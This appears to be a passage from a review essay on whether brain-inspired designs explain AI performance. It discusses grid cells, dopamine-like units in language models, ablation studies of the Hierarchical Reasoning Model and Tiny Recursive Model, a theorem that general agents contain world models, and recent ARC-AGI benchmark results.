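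Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, though they have proposed a theory themselves. They don't think fine-tuning is a decisive objection, because the brain could use the right settings. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem. But they conclude that networks do reliably learn grid cells if they have to integrate paths, represent position accurately and keep to biological limits such as low, nonnegative activity. It is still unclear exactly which limits are necessary.

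Even when a network develops grid cells, it may not use them as the brain does. Dorrell and Whittington describe studies of standard recurrent networks in which other units, active in parallel bands across the arena, do the path integration, so the network can keep track of its position without its grid cells. But in mice, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells and spared other spatial cells made path integration worse. The network and the brain therefore seem to use different algorithms, despite having similar-looking units.

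Regression had suggested a much closer match. In a 2021 study, networks of this kind predicted activity in the mouse's entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found, almost as well as other mice did. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suspect that the networks scored well because their activity was varied, which gave the regression more patterns to combine. They measured this variety with

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

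where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent pattern of activity. If four patterns vary equally, with λ = 1 for each, D is 16/4 = 4. If the values are 7, 1, 1 and 1, D is 100/52, or about 1.9. Networks with higher D had higher prediction scores, and other groups found the same relationship in monkey vision and human hearing. The evidence is only a correlation, but it offers an explanation for high scores that doesn't require a shared mechanism.

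### Dopamine-like units in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report signals resembling value and TD error in language models, which nobody designed to resemble the brain's reward system. To look for value, they trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether the model's answer to a problem would be correct. After they removed the probe's least important inputs, it predicted about as well using less than 1% of the model's units, which they call value neurons.

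To look for TD errors, the researchers stopped the model after each paragraph of its answer and had it finish the answer many times to estimate its chance of success. If a paragraph raises that chance from 0.4 to 0.9, the TD error is 0.5, ignoring discounting. A second probe could predict large TD errors from a small set of units, which the researchers call dopamine neurons. One unit's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

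In one model, the researchers also switched off 1% of the units in a single layer, and did this separately for four layers. The intact model solved 75.2% of a set of math problems. Average accuracy fell to 20.3% when they switched off the top value neurons, compared with 74.6% when they switched off random units. Switching off value neurons had little effect on factual recall in the one layer where they tested it.

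Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. Some of the value neurons may just be units with unusually strong activity, so disabling them could disrupt reasoning for reasons unrelated to value. The processor's "Donkey Kong transistors" are another reason for caution. The main models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so they are not examples of systems that never learned from reward.

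Xu and colleagues show that the model's activity contains information about TD errors and that the probe can use it to choose better reasoning steps. The comparison with dopamine is still incomplete, because stimulating dopamine neurons in rats changes what the animals learn, and the researchers have not shown that the model learns from its "dopamine neurons".

### Two ways to interpret the resemblance

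If dopamine-like signals also appear in ordinary language models, finding them in an actor-critic agent is weak evidence that its design is special. If 90% of agents with a built-in critic and 80% of language models had such signals, finding them would multiply the odds that a system has a built-in critic by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13.

The opposite interpretation is that good learners converge on the same solutions. Any system that works through long problems benefits from knowing whether it is making progress, so a value signal might emerge even if no engineer builds one in. If so, the brain's use of value signals is less likely to be an accident of evolution, but the case for copying the brain's architecture is also weaker, since a different architecture could learn the signal by itself.

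The grid-cell dispute shows why convergence must be tested case by case. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete point out that different tasks can lead to the same solution and that one task can have many solutions. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), for example, reports grid-like units in a network that navigated by vision and had no memory. Similar units therefore don't show that two systems learned the same task, let alone that they use the same algorithm.

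### Tests that can tell mechanisms apart

Predictions count for more when researchers make them before seeing the data. Distributional reinforcement learning, for example, led researchers to differences among dopamine neurons that they had not been looking for. Older, hand-designed models of grid cells correctly predicted that the relationships between cells would stay the same in different environments. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete think it very unlikely that the trained networks would have predicted grid cells if nobody had already known about them.

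Interventions are most informative when researchers make matching changes in the brain and the network. Campbell and colleagues tested the brain side of the comparison with TD learning by stimulating the striatum. For language models, the matching experiment would be to alter the dopamine-like units during training and see whether the model learns something different.

Researchers also need to compare a brain-like model with rivals on cases where their predictions differ. Golan and colleagues recommend "controversial stimuli", images chosen because two models make different predictions about them. The red banana is an example. At least one rival should be a capable system that is clearly not brain-like. Otherwise, a high score might reflect only what all good models share.

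An experiment on replay could combine these tests. Researchers would train two agents on the same maze, one with a learned world model and one that only replays stored experience. Before testing any rats, they would disrupt imagination in the first agent and replay in the second, and record which choices each agent gets wrong. They would then disrupt replay in rats and check which agent's mistakes are more like the rats' mistakes.

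## How to test whether the brain-inspired part causes the performance

The brain-inspired part of a system may contribute little to its high score. Researchers have run unusually thorough ablations on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle-solving network from 2025. HRM has no world model or actor, so its results are not direct evidence about agents such as Dreamer, but the same kind of test would work on those agents.

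### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, start from the observation that higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas. HRM copies this with a fast module and a slow one:

fast state ← f(fast state, slow state, puzzle), several times

slow state ← g(slow state, fast state), once

The slow module is meant to plan and the fast one to work out the details. In the standard setting, one pass through the network consists of six updates (fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow), and HRM then reads its answer from the slow state.

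Two more mechanisms control how many passes HRM makes:

- Outer refinement loop: HRM starts each new pass from the state it has already reached, for up to 16 passes. During training, it receives the correct answer after every pass and adjusts its weights each time, so it learns to improve a partly correct answer.
- Learned halting: After each pass, HRM estimates the value of stopping and the value of continuing. Stopping is worth 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If HRM estimates its chance of being right at 0.6 now and 0.8 after another pass, it should continue.

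Wang and colleagues compare the refinement loop to brain rhythms that regulate when learning occurs, and halting to the way people switch between quick and deliberate thinking. They also chose a learning rule that traces errors back through only the last update of each module, partly because they consider this more plausible for a brain than tracing them through every update.

HRM scored about 41% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million parameters. In each task, the solver sees two or three pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In a press release carried by ACN Newswire (2025), Guan Wang, the founder of the company behind HRM, credited the model's "brain-inspired architecture" and predicted that it would "reach, then surpass, human intelligence".

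An ordinary transformer of the same size scored 21%, but HRM differed from it in both its modules and its repeated passes, so the comparison couldn't show which of them helped. Wang and colleagues also found that activity in the trained slow module was about three times as varied as in the fast one. The ratio between high and low areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

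### What ARC Prize found

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM in August 2025. According to its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Some drop from the 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks was expected, since the two sets may not be equally difficult, but this drop was fairly large. If HRM had simply overfitted to the public tasks, its score might have fallen to 10% or less. ARC Prize called the 32% impressive for such a small model but did not consider the 2% meaningful progress.

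ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time and measured the effect on the public tasks:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with a plain transformer of equal size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow one refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | About twice the score |
| Use learned halting in training instead of a fixed 16 passes | Higher by a few points at most |
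| Train only on the evaluation tasks' examples | 31% instead of 41% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost the same score |

The plain transformer had as many parameters as HRM but used less computation, which may explain part of the 5-point gap. ARC Prize also didn't tune the transformer's settings, and tuning might have raised its score. Both caveats suggest that HRM's two modules contribute less than the full gap. With only one pass, the transformer and HRM performed about equally well.

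Refinement mattered most during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, when both were tested with a single pass.

HRM normally trained on the worked examples from the 400 evaluation tasks, without their test answers, and on 560 other tasks. When the other tasks were left out, its score fell by only 10 points, to 31%, so most of the score came from learning the evaluation tasks themselves. Even then, HRM could transfer what it learned from one evaluation task to another. ARC Prize guessed that training on each task separately would give about 21%, but did not run that experiment.

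A second group found that HRM could do without the slow module. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed it and doubled the number of layers in the fast one. The new version performed about as well or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. At test time, learned halting did not improve accuracy, and running every pass worked best.

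ARC Prize points out that HRM's refinement loop is similar to one in the Universal Transformer, an earlier AI design. Supporters could argue that the loop is brain-inspired too, since the brain has many feedback connections and Wang and colleagues cite them. But supporters need to say before the test which part they consider brain-like, and for HRM the main candidate was the pair of fast and slow modules.

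### A smaller model without the brain theory

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced HRM's two networks with one much smaller network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM still keeps two states, but their explanation is simpler. One holds the current answer and the other holds the intermediate working.

With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. ARC Prize gave the paper first place in its 2025 paper awards. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested which parts mattered on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles with 1,000 training examples:

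| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with one state instead of two | 71.9% |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |
| TRM with HRM's shortened learning rule | 56.5% |

Keeping two states improved performance, but giving each state its own network did not. Restoring HRM's supposedly more brain-like learning rule reduced performance the most. The rule requires the network's states to have settled before it is applied, and *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that HRM violates this assumption. HRM also tends to stay in the first stable state it reaches, even if that state represents a wrong answer.

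### Several speeds in one network

The idea of fast and slow processing has since received better support. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, use one network with a single state made up of many numbers that change at different speeds. Each number s updates by the rule

s ← (1 − a)s + a × new output

where a ranges from 1 to 1/49. With a = 1, the new output replaces the old value completely. With a = 1/49, the value moves only about 2% of the way toward the new output. The network reads its answer from the slower half of the numbers, so a passing mistake in the fast half has little effect on it.

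This model solved 91.2% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. It solved 81.9% when every number changed at the same speed, with a = 1/7, and 55.0% without any averaging. Using a range of speeds therefore raised the score by about 9 percentage points, with the network and training otherwise unchanged.

This is good evidence that processing at several speeds can help, as HRM's developers thought, but the model has no separate planner. Glass and colleagues argue that slow averages help by making it harder for a network to memorize its training puzzles, an explanation that doesn't involve the brain.

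Separate modules may still help on some tasks. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate modules with the same number of parameters. Shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and a simulation called the Game of Life, and the two were almost equal on arithmetic.

### Whether the slow module really plans

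In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) looked inside HRM to see what its modules do. They first confirmed that a recurrent transformer with only one state could match HRM on Sudoku, while networks that didn't repeatedly refine their answers did much worse.

They then interfered with each state while HRM was solving puzzles. On Sudoku, the slow state seemed to hold the developing solution. Freezing it early reduced the share of correct cells by 9.1 points, while freezing the fast state made almost no difference.

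On mazes, the fast state seemed to hold the developing path. Replacing it with the fast state from another maze, at any step from the fourth onward, reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the slow state the same way had little effect until the final step. The slow module therefore isn't always the planner, since each module's role depends on the task.

Rodrigues and Kang could also read information from HRM's states, such as whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule, with about 88% accuracy. But removing the patterns that carried this information hurt performance no more than removing random patterns, so HRM may not have used the information.

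HRM's developers kept its two-speed design in *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to language models and again cites the brain, this time the connections between frontal and parietal areas. To answer the criticism of HRM, a two-speed language model would have to beat a one-speed recurrent model with the same parameter count, data and computation.

### Brain-inspired planning in reinforcement learning

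Reinforcement learning offers a more favorable case. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a doctoral thesis, aims to help agents handle environments that differ from the ones they trained in.

One method imitates how people focus on a few relevant things when they plan. The agent has a learned world model, and an attention mechanism limits each prediction to a few objects. Zhao trained agents with and without this limit in simple grid worlds, then tested them in unfamiliar ones of varying difficulty. Planning helped the agents in unfamiliar worlds, and the limit helped further.

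Another method deals with imagined goals that the agent can't reach, like a baker's plan to have bread ready in five minutes. Zhao found that most planning agents that use a generative model to propose goals treat these goals as reachable. Inspired by how the human brain rejects delusional intentions, Zhao added a component that learns to estimate whether a goal is reachable. This component significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.

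Zhao's comparisons are better evidence than HRM's original one because they add or remove a specific part of an agent and measure performance in unfamiliar environments. But they don't test whether the part helps because it resembles the brain. An engineer who knew no neuroscience might also think of checking whether a goal is possible. To find out whether the resemblance matters, researchers would need to compare Zhao's part with one that does the same job in a less brain-like way.

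### A fair test of the GAN proposal

Dargazany's GAN-plus-actor-critic design needs this kind of comparison, because the original experiment solved one task without testing what the GAN contributed. A fair test would have four arms:

1. Model-free: plain DDPG.
2. Ordinary model: an actor, a critic and a network that learns to predict the next state by reducing its average error.
3. Adversarial model with brain-like wiring: the same design, with a GAN's generator as the world model.
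4. Adversarial model with different wiring: the same parts as in the third arm, connected in a way that contradicts the brain analogy.

The brain analogy can be tested only if it specifies how the parts of the network are connected. Dargazany places the critic and the discriminator in two pathways of the basal ganglia that both begin in the striatum, and the actor in the cerebellum. In a network that matches this anatomy, the critic and discriminator could share their first layers while the actor has its own. In the fourth arm, the discriminator would share those layers with the actor instead, with the total number of parameters unchanged.

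This alternative might fail for reasons unrelated to the brain, so researchers should also try a version whose actor and critic share layers. Dargazany doesn't say which layers to share, so supporters of the proposal should agree on which version counts as brain-like before the experiment begins.

The agents in all four arms should learn from the simulator's reward. If the discriminator supplied the reward in some arms, those agents would be pursuing a different goal, and a difference in score could come from either the reward or the component being tested.

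#### Making the comparison equal

Each arm should have the same number of parameters, the same amount of real experience and the same total computation, including that used to train the discriminator. The model-free agent would need a larger actor and critic to reach the same number of parameters. But larger networks sometimes do worse. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled TRM's layers and reduced its repetitions to keep the computation similar, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. The researchers should therefore also test the model-free agent at its normal size.

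Each arm should also get the same amount of tuning, on tasks that don't appear in the final test. A neglected baseline can make a new model look better than it is. Glass and colleagues found a mistake in how TRM's training data handled rotated and reflected mazes. After they corrected it, TRM's best score averaged 94.5%, compared with the published 85.3%. Their own model scored 94.2%, which would have looked about 9 points better than TRM against the published figure.

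#### How many runs it would take

Training the same network twice can give very different results because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. In two runs with different random seeds, Glass and colleagues' final TRM networks solved 70.0% and 84.6% of the Sudoku puzzles, a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, researchers would need about 64 runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between two arms at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 3 points, they would need only about 7. A small pilot study could estimate the variation before the main experiment.

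#### Testing on unfamiliar tasks

The agents should train on many simulated arms with different lengths, weights and goals, and then be tested on combinations they have never seen. Some tasks should include random events or objects that hide one another, which Dargazany expected to be difficult.

Scores on familiar tasks can be misleading, because the version of a network that scores higher on them can generalize much worse. Shakhvalieva and colleagues used arithmetic puzzles to compare several ways of tracing errors back through their network. With one method, the network scored 99.6% on puzzles with answers in the training range but only 17.9% on puzzles with larger answers. With another, it scored 96.3% in the training range and 71.2% on larger answers.

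#### What the results would mean

| Result on unfamiliar tasks | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| All four arms do about equally well | The world model doesn't help |
| The three arms with a world model do equally well and beat the model-free arm | A world model helps, but adversarial training and brain-like wiring don't add anything |
| Both adversarial arms do equally well and beat the ordinary model | Adversarial training helps, but the brain-like wiring doesn't |
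| The brain-like arm beats all the others, including both versions of the fourth arm | The brain-like wiring helps |
| The fourth arm beats the brain-like arm | The brain analogy led to a worse design |

The researchers should decide in advance the largest difference that counts as "equal", such as 2 points. A small experiment that finds no difference between two arms doesn't show that they are equal, because it might have had too few runs to detect one.

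The fourth row would be the best result for Dargazany, but only if it held across most of the tasks. If the brain-like wiring did better on some tasks and worse on others, as separate modules did in Shakhvalieva and colleagues' comparison, engineers would have a reason to try it but not to prefer it in general.

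## Whether resemblance to the brain shows that a design is general

A brain-like part could raise an agent's score on every benchmark without bringing the agent closer to general intelligence. Two of the claims in the argument for AGI are directly about generality. One is that the design is sufficient for general intelligence, and the other is that something like it is necessary.

### The brain as an existence proof

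The brain proves that a physical system can be generally intelligent while using very little power. If a brain uses 20 watts, the electricity for 90 minutes of thinking would cost about 0.6 cents, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The human brain shows that AGI is physically possible, since an exact working copy of one would presumably be generally intelligent. It is much weaker support for a particular design, because the design copies only a few of the brain's features. A mouse has all the main parts that the proposals draw on (a cortex, a hippocampus, a striatum and dopamine neurons), but it isn't generally intelligent.

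Supporters can fairly reply that they claim the design is sufficient only if it is large enough and trained well enough, and that a mouse's brain is small. But then generality depends partly on size and training, and resemblance to the brain doesn't show how much of either is enough.

### One best algorithm

Steven Byrnes gives a different reason to expect AGI to resemble the brain. Some problems have one best algorithm, and the brain may use the best one for figuring things out and getting things done. His example is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. For 1,024 measurements, the obvious method takes about a million steps, while the fast Fourier transform takes about 10,000. People have invented the fast method independently several times, and Byrnes would expect aliens to use a version of it too. He offers the comparison with the brain as a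 possibility and says it is not a strong argument.

One difficulty is that general intelligence, unlike the Fourier transform, is not an exactly defined problem with a right answer. Even for a task as simple as sorting a list, the best method depends on how much memory is available and whether the list is already nearly in order. Brains and data centers also work under different limits. Neurons are slow and use little energy, whereas chips are fast, and engineers can copy what one machine has learned to thousands of others.

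The example also weakens the case for studying the brain. If several people found the fast Fourier transform independently because they were working on the same problem, engineers who never study the brain might find its algorithm too. Byrnes accepts this and thinks researchers might reinvent the algorithm instead of reverse-engineering it.

### A theorem about what general agents contain

The best support for the necessity claim is mathematical. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The paper uses "world model" narrowly, to mean an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the present state and an action.

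The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an oven's igniter works 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to find out whether a robot has learned this. The robot can achieve its goal by pressing a red button and then having the igniter work at most k times in ten tries, or by pressing a blue button and then having it work more than k times in ten tries. The robot can't influence the igniter, so the best it can do is pick the more likely outcome.

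When k is 6, the chance of more than six successes is about 65%, so a good robot presses the blue button. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is about 62%, so it presses the red one. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. The researcher gets this estimate from the robot's choices alone and can repeat the procedure for every state and action.

The theorem limits how wrong the estimate can be:

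error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here P is the true probability, and n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence. δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent, so δ = 0.1 means it succeeds at least 90% as often. For the igniter, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 if n is 11 and 0.07 if n is 101. If n is 1,001, even an agent with δ = 0.9 must have a model accurate to about 0.06.

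The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and its rules never change.
- The agent can observe the state fully and can get from any state to any other.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- The agent stays within the failure rate δ on every goal with up to n subgoals, although the proof uses only a small set of these goals.

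Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. In an experiment, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the last assumption, but the researchers still recovered a model that was fairly accurate on average. The model became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

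*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe everything. An agent that makes some random choices must still learn about its environment, but the model researchers can recover from it is less accurate.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that the original condition is unrealistic. They prove that, for any failure rate below 100%, a suboptimal agent of a common type will fail more often than that on some sufficiently long goal. Their guarantee therefore covers one transition at a time. For example, an online shopping agent might predict the login page accurately but have a poor model of the rest of the site. The basic version of their test needs the true probability as an input, so it can confirm what an agent has learned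 only where people already know that probability.

All these results are about what an agent contains, not how engineers build it or whether it resembles a brain. The original theorem covers any agent that meets the conditions, whatever its architecture and training. The agent doesn't need a separate network for its world model, a critic, or practice in imagination. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. Another version of the paper is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" is the better word because "need" could suggest that engineers have to build the model in.

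Richens and colleagues suggest that if a general agent has to learn a world model anyway, engineers have less reason to prefer model-free designs, and it may be better to work on the model directly. This advice is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on how brains work.

### What a copy might leave out

Engineers can imitate the brain's areas, circuits, cells or learning rules. If they choose the wrong level of detail, they might leave out whatever makes the brain general.

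Byrnes replies that most of the brain's complexity doesn't matter for AGI, because a learning algorithm is much simpler than both what it learns and the cells or chips that run it. For example, many people can train an image classifier, but nobody can explain all of its millions of trained weights. He also mentions a man who has a job despite having no cerebellum.

The case of the man without a cerebellum is a problem for two proposals that match brain areas to parts of an agent. Doya's scheme puts the world model in the cerebellum, and Dargazany's puts the actor there. If a person can live and work without a cerebellum, either those parts are somewhere else or another area has taken over their job. Cases like this can help rule out parts of the brain, but they don't identify the learning rule engineers should copy.

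Another objection is that evolution gave the brain a lot to start with, including innate structure, drives and a body, followed by a long childhood. Byrnes thinks more than 90% of the human brain, including the whole cortex, learns from scratch. On this view, a foal can walk within an hour of birth because of brainstem reflexes, not because evolution trained its cortex in advance. He says a few neuroscientists agree with him, a few disagree, and most have never considered the idea.

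Even if Byrnes is right, the brain's general intelligence depends on more than a world model, an actor and a critic. He thinks evolution also supplied the architecture of the learning algorithms and a reward function that includes curiosity and social instincts. An adult of 32 has also had about a billion seconds of experience.

Rao and colleagues emphasize the body. A person can learn what "soft" means by pressing an avocado, while a language model trained only on text learns which words tend to go with "soft". Rao and colleagues are probably right that the model misses something, but to show that a general intelligence needs a body, they would have to find intellectual tasks that a system can't learn without one.

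### Birds and airplanes

Philosophers call an ability multiply realizable if physically different systems can have it. Flight is an example. A bird gets both lift and thrust by flapping its wings, while an airplane gets lift from fixed wings and thrust from its engines, so an engineer who insisted on flapping would be copying a feature that flight doesn't require.

A defender of brain-like AI can answer that airplanes do have wings, and that a world model may be like the wing while the brain's wiring is like the feathers. The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports this answer for world models, but it doesn't cover critics, prediction errors or a hierarchy of cortical areas. Engineers needed aerodynamics and experiments to work out which features of birds mattered for flight, and researchers likewise need theory and experiments to work out which features of brains matter for general intelligence.

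Very different systems can solve some of the same puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for short programs to explain the examples in a puzzle. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. The best language models now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so multiple realizability, the idea that different designs can produce the same ability, doesn't mean that every design works equally well. AlexNot's developers also cite cognitive science and a theory of how the brain shares information, so even a program with no neural network can count as brain-inspired.

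### A list of parts is not an algorithm

Yu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-inspired AI Agent*, propose a route to AGI in which ten modules of an agent correspond to areas of the cortex. The modules include perception, planning, memory, emotion and language. An image-recognition network would serve as the primary visual cortex, and a language model as part of the prefrontal cortex. Yu and colleagues report no experiments.

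The paper's table assigns decision-making, reasoning and optimization at least partly to the same area, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. An engineer can't work out from this what to compute. The language model would have to do the hardest work, so if the agent turned out to be generally intelligent, the language model might be the main reason.

Such lists can give a research program a starting point, and researchers can fill in the details later. But the missing details may be the hard part. For example, LeCun leaves his configurator unspecified, and Byrnes thinks nobody has yet invented the brain's learning algorithm.

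### Language models trained with reinforcement learning

Leading language models are the hardest systems to reconcile with the view that AGI requires close imitation of the brain. They first learn to predict text, which makes them generative models, and then improve through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model of that name as the result of years of research on both kinds of training and on alignment. The model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

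By late 2026, these models do research mathematics and long software tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

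A single language model can prove theorems, write software and play games. This is better evidence for the broad recipe of combining generative models with reinforcement learning than any of Dreamer's results. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks, but with a new network for each one.

The same evidence weakens the case for closer imitation, because these models do not copy the brain's anatomy. They have no part that corresponds to the striatum, and they produce both predictions and actions in a single stream of text. Rao and colleagues point out that the attention mechanism in transformers was inspired by human attention, and that neural networks go back to an early mathematical model of neurons. Brain research did contribute to these models, but that supports using the brain as a source of ideas, which is a much more modest view than that designs should imitate it closely.

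Supporters of brain-like AI therefore have to choose between two versions of the recipe. The broad version combines any generative model with any reinforcement learning. It now has impressive results, but engineers can follow it without knowing any neuroscience. The narrow version requires a separate world model, actor and critic. This would tell engineers more about what to build, but language models have become more general without that structure.

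Language models don't yet refute the claim that AGI requires the narrow version, because that would take a system that people agree is generally intelligent. They also don't show that the recipe alone explains their success, since they use enormous amounts of text and computation too. Frieder (2026) concludes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* that the high scores of one such system came from many design and training choices, not from any single component.

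### How Byrnes, LeCun and Rao answer

In 2025, Byrnes predicted that language models and similar systems would level off before becoming very powerful. He uses "AGI" to mean systems that can, among other things, invent new science and run companies on their own. Models that prove major theorems have come closer to inventing new science, so his prediction now looks weaker, although progress could still level off. Even if the prediction is wrong, Byrnes has another reason to study brain-like AGI. He thinks researchers should prepare for every plausible algorithm because nobody knows which one will lead to AGI.

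LeCun replies that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching the world. Language models' success in mathematics and programming doesn't refute this, because both deal in symbols and a computer can often check the answer. A better test would be whether engineers can build a robot, mainly from a language model, that does unfamiliar jobs in unfamiliar kitchens. If they did, LeCun's position would be much harder to defend.

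Rao and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that reinforcement learning which treats each word as an action gives a language model only "pseudo-actions", and that models which reason step by step still generalize poorly. Their main example, ARC-AGI-2, is out of date. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%.

The case for memory and world models has held up better. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games in which the player sees a colored grid and a list of allowed actions but isn't told the rules or the goal. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on these games by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and by compressing the history of long games.

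Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the same model write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to its weights. Part of the gain may come from replaying weak games at a higher setting and keeping the better score.

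So memory and an explicit world model can help a great deal, as Rao and colleagues expected. But Zeng and colleagues used stored text as the memory and a computer program as the world model, and they took their inspiration from how physicists work, not from the cortex.

### What would show that a system is general

#### Transfer to unfamiliar kinds of task

A general system should cope with kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on. ARC-AGI-3 tests this in a limited way, and scores have risen quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September under the standard setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for keeping the model's reasoning between moves.

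GPT-6 Astra also built world models as it played. In one test where it could run code, it had to get through a maze with guards. It first wrote a program to find a path, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

ARC Prize doesn't consider this AGI. The games share one format, their rules involve no chance, and each has a fixed goal, so they are much simpler than the real world. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas. Success at several kinds of task that have little in common, such as playing an unfamiliar game, using a new scientific instrument and doing a job in a strange kitchen, would be stronger evidence of transfer.

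#### Learning speed compared with people

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. When its reasoning was kept between moves, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

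By this measure, the model learns new games faster than a typical person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline used to be the second-best player on each level, which was harder to beat. Counting actions also leaves out the thinking behind them. The model's run cost about $17,000 for a whole set of games, while people received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they completed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A fuller comparison would report actions, time and energy for each game.

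#### Continual learning

People keep what they learn and build on it for years, but there is much less evidence that AI systems can do this. In Frieder's system, which scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, the agents keep files of the rules they have confirmed, the ideas they have ruled out and any scripts they might reuse. These files remain after the model's working memory fills up, but the system doesn't train any of the model's weights on the test games.

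Researchers could test continual learning by giving an agent fifty different games in a row. The agent should need fewer actions on later games than an agent that starts each one afresh, and it should still play the first game well at the end. A brain-inspired proposal from Rao and colleagues could help. They suggest that a model should store important episodes and train on new combinations of them during an offline "sleep" phase. If a model with this phase did better than one that only kept notes, the result would be evidence that their proposal now lacks.

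#### Gains that persist with scale

A brain-like part might help a small model but make no difference to a large one. The effect of memory on ARC-AGI-3 scores shows why this is hard to judge. The table compares scores under the standard setup, in which a model must rely on whatever notes it keeps, with scores when it can use its developer's own memory features. The figures come from ARC Prize and Faisal.

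| Model | Standard setup | Developer's memory features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |

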